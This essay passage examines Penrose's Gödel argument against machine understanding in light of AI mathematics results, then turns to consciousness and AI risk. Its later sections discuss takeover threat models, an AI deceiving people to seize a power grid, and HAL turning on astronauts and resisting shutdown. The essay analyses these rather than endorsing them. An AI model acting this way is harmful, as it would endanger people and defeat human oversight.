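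When the program practiced on some of the puzzles and was tested on the rest, it still solved 88%, which suggests it hadn't only learned particular puzzles. But when it practiced on one of Penrose's positions and was tested on a different one, it scored only about 12%. A person who had grasped why the first position was a draw would probably find the second much easier. Penrose was therefore right that the program lacked something people have, a general idea of a blockade that carries over to new cases. Zahavy and colleagues describe this as a familiar difficulty with unfamiliar situations, and say there is "no fundamental or incomputable problem" in solving the puzzles. That seems right, because practice alone wouldn't have taken the program from 4% to 96% if the draws were beyond computation. These figures are from 2023, so they don't show how today's engines or language models would do.

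Penrose gave Fink examples of symmetrical chess positions in which people outperform computers by moving to a higher level of abstraction, where a proof of the draw becomes clear. Fink added that if machines can't abstract in this way, they are unlikely to surprise us with original insights. Penrose's remark about these positions had some truth in it, but Fink's forecast about research has proved much less accurate.

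### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about points in the plane. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials, with the company's AI, Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that a computer had already checked the proof by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 results at once.

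On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every number that the function sends to zero lies on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size.

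Claude had failed at the same problem only months before. In that attempt, described in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026), it drew on earlier human research to improve a related result, raising the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Alpöge worked with Claude on the full proof and wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

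These successes are part of a wider pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This suggests that the machines are not succeeding mainly by searching for counterexamples, which is closer to brute force.

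### What the Riemann proof does to Penrose's argument

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that it proves exactly the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, and several independent programs accepted every step. Sutherland found that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

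The proof is a derivation in a formal system of the kind Gödel's theorem covers. Gödel showed that such a system leaves some truths unproved, but he never showed that the Riemann hypothesis was one of them, and the proof shows that it isn't. In principle, a very simple program could have found the proof by listing every possible Lean derivation, shortest first, until it reached one that worked. This would have taken far longer than the age of the universe, but running time is irrelevant to Penrose's formal argument. The argument never implied that a machine couldn't prove this theorem, so the proof doesn't refute the argument.

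The proof does weaken the informal belief that machines without understanding can't find deep new mathematics. Williams recalls that in March the mathematician Terence Tao said people value such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. Tao had also speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. This proof is so long and rough that it is too early to say whether it contains the sort of new ideas Tao had in mind. But nobody could have found it by trying derivations one after another. The search needed very good guesses about what to try, and computers now make the kind of guess that Feferman had counted as evidence against a computational mind.

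Penrose seems to have made no public response to any of these results as of early December 2026, but it isn't hard to construct one for him. He has always granted that machines outdo people at many tasks, and he could treat the Riemann proof as the most impressive piece of artificial cleverness so far. He could add that people posed the question, spent more than 160 years finding out why it mattered, and built the mathematics that Claude learned from. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a colleague who argued along these lines less than a week after the news, saying that no AI has ever come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström regards this as moving the goalposts, and he has a point. Hardly any human mathematician has come up with such a question either, and nobody concludes that the rest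 don't understand mathematics.

A stronger reply is that the proof has so far given people very little understanding. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have traditionally contained ideas that mathematicians can grasp and share, but that a machine can check a formal proof without anyone grasping it. Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett (2026) in *After the heroes*, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge first said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. A much shorter Lean version, of 76,000 lines, appeared within five days, and computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it. People may therefore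 understand the proof fairly soon.

Penrose would find this complaint familiar, since it resembles what Steen taught him about trusting a proof. But the complaint is about what human readers get from the proof, so it doesn't settle whether Claude understood anything while finding it. If a reclusive mathematician had produced the same 60,000 unreadable pages, people would have complained about the writing but still assumed that the author understood the subject.

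### What failure could he still point to?

Penrose's case would gain most from a mathematical truth that people can see but no machine can reach. He offered a candidate in a 2018 talk in Geneva, where he said that people can understand infinity and computers can't. His example was evidently Goodstein's theorem, though the captions of the talk are rough. The theorem concerns sequences such as the one that starts with 4, written using only 2s as 2². Changing every 2 to a 3 gives 3³, or 27, and subtracting 1 leaves 26. Writing 26 using powers of 3, changing every 3 to a 4, and subtracting 1 again gives 41. The sequence continues 60, 83, 109. It eventually comes back down to zero, as it does from any starting number, even though it seems bound to grow forever and no computer could ever run through all the steps.

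Peano arithmetic can't prove this theorem. People prove it by matching each number in the sequence with an infinite "ordinal" number. The ordinals get smaller at every step, and a descending sequence of ordinals can't go on forever. But this argument is a short derivation in ordinary set theory, and a computer can check it or search for it like any other. Neither a person nor a machine has to run through the sequence step by step. The example shows that Peano arithmetic is limited, which everyone accepts, but a machine needn't be confined to it.

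Ordinary good sense looks more promising. Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Such a machine would suit Penrose surprisingly well, since it would be very much what he means by clever, and the mathematician in his cartoon has much the same problem. But failing to plan a wedding this year would be weak evidence, for the same reason that Fritz's mistake was. Penrose needs a failure that persists however much the machines improve, and nobody has found one.

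If machines can eventually do everything people can, Penrose will have to fall back on the view he associates with Searle, and his only remaining argument against them will be that they are not conscious.

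## What Penrose thinks the danger is, and whether a machine could be conscious

Penrose's main concern about AI is "that people will believe machines actually understand things". He doesn't expect machines to take over the world. Fink, writing in 2020, contrasts him with Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others who signed a 2015 open letter calling for research into the possible catastrophic consequences of the singularity.

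Penrose doubts the singularity mainly because of his view of computation. His remark that the experts keep moving its date back is a weak argument, since a delayed event can still happen. In a 2012 interview for the University of Oxford, he recalled a radio discussion between Marvin Minsky and Edward Fredkin, two computer scientists who believed that people are computers. They imagined two machines talking to each other across a room. In the time it took you to walk over to them, the machines would have told each other more than the human race had ever communicated. Penrose said he could see the logic of this if what people do is computation, but he didn't think it was. The broadcast helped prompt him to write *The Emperor's New Mind*.

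Penrose concedes that something like superhuman machines would follow if the mind were a computer. He doesn't argue that they would be too expensive or are centuries away, so his confidence that they won't arrive depends almost entirely on the argument from Gödel. He told Times Higher Education in 1995 that he objected to the idea of computers taking over the world because he thought it was "unreal", not because he disliked it.

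By the This Is World interview in 2025, his worry seems to have shifted from understanding to consciousness. The machine-made summary by mk_thisisit attributes to Penrose the view that the greatest risk in AI is people thinking that machines are conscious. It adds that the risk would be even greater if they really were conscious, without attributing that opinion to anyone. The English is garbled here, so neither remark is safe to quote as his exact words.

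Penrose may regard the worries of 2020 and 2025 as the same, since he thinks nothing can understand without being conscious. But the beliefs he worries about would lead people into different mistakes. Someone who thinks a chatbot understands medicine may follow its advice instead of seeing a doctor. Someone who thinks it is conscious may feel guilty about deleting it, or campaign for its rights. People already debate such rights in public, and *Microsoft AI CEO warns against trying to build conscious machines* (Christopher, 2026) reports a warning on the subject from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

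### Harm without awareness

People who fear that AI will wipe out humanity think Penrose is worrying about the wrong thing. One of them, Liron Shapira, a podcaster and member of the campaign group PauseAI, responded to the 2025 interview in Doom Debates' *Roger Penrose is WRONG about Gödel's Theorem and AI Consciousness* (2025), about two weeks after the interview appeared. He calls Penrose a genius whose worldview is "totally implausible". Most of the 92-minute episode is about Gödel, computation and consciousness, and the chapter on Penrose's view of AI risk lasts little more than a minute.

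Shapira gives his own reasons for expecting disaster in *Will AI actually destroy humanity* (2026), a debate recorded at a conference in Berkeley. He makes three claims:

1. AI vastly more capable than any human is coming soon.
2. Its builders won't manage to align the first such systems, which means giving them aims that are good for people.
3. Even if they do, a world containing such systems will settle into a state that is lethal for humans.

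None of these claims mentions consciousness. Connor Leahy, who also campaigns on AI risk, explains on the Clearer Thinking podcast why an AI could be dangerous without it. Resources, energy and knowledge are useful for whatever goal a system has, so a sufficiently intelligent system will tend to disempower anyone who gets in its way. Leahy says the AI doesn't have to hate us to do this.

Penrose could answer this only with his claim that there are things machines can't do. His claim that they have no experience wouldn't help, because a chess program can win without feeling anything. But he has always treated consciousness as something that affects behavior. In the Oxford interview he rejected the idea that it comes along "as a passenger" while the brain's machinery does the work. He thinks no computation could do what consciousness does for us. If that includes something a machine would need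 to overpower people, Shapira's first claim is doubtful.

Penrose's cartoon of the mathematician and the tiger suggests that if it takes general understanding to trap a mammoth, a machine without any might be equally bad at trapping people. This is the best answer available to him, but he hasn't said which practical abilities are out of reach, and Gödel's theorem doesn't identify any. A machine trying to seize control of a power grid would have to find security flaws, deceive people and plan ahead, but it wouldn't have to prove its own consistency. Aaronson jokes about this in *Can computers become conscious?*, his reply to Penrose at a 2016 symposium. He imagines that "humanity has the last laugh" in one respect, because the AIs that surpass us and kill us all still can't see that standard set theory is consistent.

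Aaronson also points out that a view like Penrose's would suggest that AI research can proceed at full speed. It would be risky to rely on such a disputed argument for that, especially now that machines have done so well at mathematics, the subject Penrose chose to make his case. It also isn't clear that a lack of understanding would make machines safer. Penrose told Times Higher Education that understanding is how we know what computations mean and "what they are being done for". If machines can be very capable without understanding anything, that is another reason to worry about alignment, because a powerful system that didn't know what its calculations were for might follow an instruction to a disastrous result without noticing that nobody wanted it.

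### HAL, the probe and the conscious numbers

Penrose thinks consciousness would matter a great deal to what people owe a machine. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode begins with a discussion of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, his favorite film, in which HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, decides to get rid of the astronauts. Fridman asks what difference it would make if HAL were conscious. The answer, almost certainly Penrose's, is that it might then be wrong to turn HAL off.

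His more realistic case is an AI device sent to a distant planet instead of a person, partly because nobody has to pay to bring it back. But if the device is conscious, leaving it there is immoral, and its builders can't escape their responsibility to it by calling it an AI. Penrose aims this at people who think that consciousness will appear once there is enough computation, since they can't also treat advanced machines as disposable. He is right about that, but it doesn't show that their theory is false. They could accept the conclusion and bring the probe home, or at least try to find out whether it minds being left.

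HAL is also a good example of the danger that Shapira and Leahy have in mind. Penrose said he wasn't sure whether HAL was supposed to have real feelings or to be only a very sophisticated computer. The astronauts are in equal danger either way, but someone who believed that HAL was suffering might hesitate to switch it off. The false beliefs about consciousness that Penrose fears could therefore make a harmful machine more dangerous, by making people reluctant to stop it. He doesn't draw this connection himself, but it is probably the best reason for someone who fears a takeover to take his worry seriously.

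Penrose's other argument against the computational view is a story about Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Penrose thought the book was fantastic but that it drew the wrong conclusion from Gödel's theorem. Before they met, he planned to "paint him into a corner" by using Hofstadter's own arguments to show that certain very large whole numbers are conscious. This was meant to be a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a view by deriving something absurd from it. Penrose didn't give the steps on the podcast, but they were probably something like this:

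1. If consciousness is just computation, only the pattern of steps matters, not what carries them out.
2. A code like Gödel's can turn a complete record of those steps into a single enormous number.
3. That number contains the whole pattern.
4. So the number is conscious.

Hofstadter spoiled the plan by agreeing. He "simply leapt into the corner", Penrose said, and seemed to find conscious numbers perfectly reasonable.

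Someone who holds the computational view doesn't have to accept this conclusion. They can say that a computation has to actually happen, and that a record of it isn't conscious. But then they need to explain what counts as carrying out a computation. Aaronson imagines a gigantic table that lists your responses in every possible five-minute conversation, and asks whether it would be conscious if nobody ever consulted it. He also asks about a program that runs in encrypted form when the only key is in another galaxy. He has no settled answers, and thinks that anyone who claims to understand consciousness should have some. The story shows that the computational view is much more complicated than it sounds, but doesn't refute it.

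### A conscious device that is not a computer

Penrose ties consciousness to a physical event, the collapse of the wave function. Numbers don't undergo this event, so his theory doesn't imply that they could be conscious. But because the event is physical, he can't rule out every conscious machine. In 1995 he told Times Higher Education that someone who knew how to harness the right physics could in principle build a "genuinely intelligent" device, which might not even be biological. He repeated this in Oxford in 2012, when he imagined "some latter day Frankenstein" making a conscious entity out of inanimate materials. Both times he added that the result would not be a computer.

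Such a device would need more than quantum parts, since even a quantum computer only computes. Both mk_thisisit summaries include the idea that a universal quantum computer might one day lead to synthetic consciousness, but neither attributes it to Penrose. If he did say it, he must have meant a machine that also used the unknown physics, since otherwise it would contradict what he has argued since 1989. The idea could just as easily have come from the interviewer.

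The same distinction supports reading the condition quoted in Windows Central, "unless they bring new ideas", as a remark about engineers finding new physics. In the headline's version, the ideas must be the machine's own. If that were right, a machine that found an original proof might have to count as conscious, and Penrose rejects that inference.

The website also misspells "conscious" in the same sentence, so it could easily have dropped an "in" after "bring", which would nearly settle the matter. It would be safer to check the recording before quoting the line.

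If somebody built a conscious device of this kind, Penrose's point about HAL would fully apply to it. By his own account, it might also have the understanding that computers lack. On this reading, the remark that conscious machines would be an even greater risk makes sense, if it was his. Aaronson doubts, though, that new physics would help explain the device's consciousness. No computer can solve the halting problem, which is to tell for every possible program whether it will ever stop, but Aaronson finds a device that could solve it just as "robotic" as an ordinary computer. Penrose needs a further reason to think that going beyond computation would make a machine feel anything, and his proposal that each collapse comes with a bit of proto-consciousness assumes the connection without explaining it.

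### Hinton, Seth, Block and Tononi

Some eminent people already hold the belief that Penrose fears. *I Believe They're Already Conscious* (Osmar, 2026), a post on a website that promotes the idea of AI consciousness, takes its title from a statement about today's AI by Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, is also well known for warning that AI could destroy humanity.

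In a common argument for machine consciousness, which Aaronson describes as typical of his colleagues, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. The person behaves as before, and it is hard to believe that any single replacement ends their consciousness, so a brain made entirely of chips should be conscious too. Penrose would reject the premise that the chips can do the same job. If neurons do something non-computable, no ordinary chip can replace them, and the person's behavior would begin to go wrong as the replacements continued. This answer is consistent, but it depends on a physical process that nobody has found.

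Seth and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in October 2026, use neuroscience to reach a conclusion close to Penrose's, without relying on that process or Gödel's theorem. They accept that language models mimic thought and feeling "with uncanny skill", so almost any further success by machines would be compatible with their view, while each one makes Penrose's harder to defend. But their view is no reason to worry less about a takeover, because it sets no limit on what an unconscious machine could do.

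Seth (2026) differs from Penrose over what consciousness is. *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* argues that it is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, which makes Penrose's Frankenstein device, built from inanimate materials, seem unlikely to be conscious. But Seth shares Penrose's worry about appearances, and thinks creating AI that even seems conscious is a bad idea.

Tononi founded integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. Penrose complained to Fridman that he had heard supporters of this theory say that consciousness isn't computational. If so, he asked, "what in the hell is it?" Tononi's answer is that consciousness depends on how the hardware is physically organized, so two machines could run the same program and only one be conscious. Penrose is looking for a process that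 no computer could simulate. Integrated information theory doesn't need one, so its supporters can deny that a computer is conscious while allowing that it might do everything a person does.
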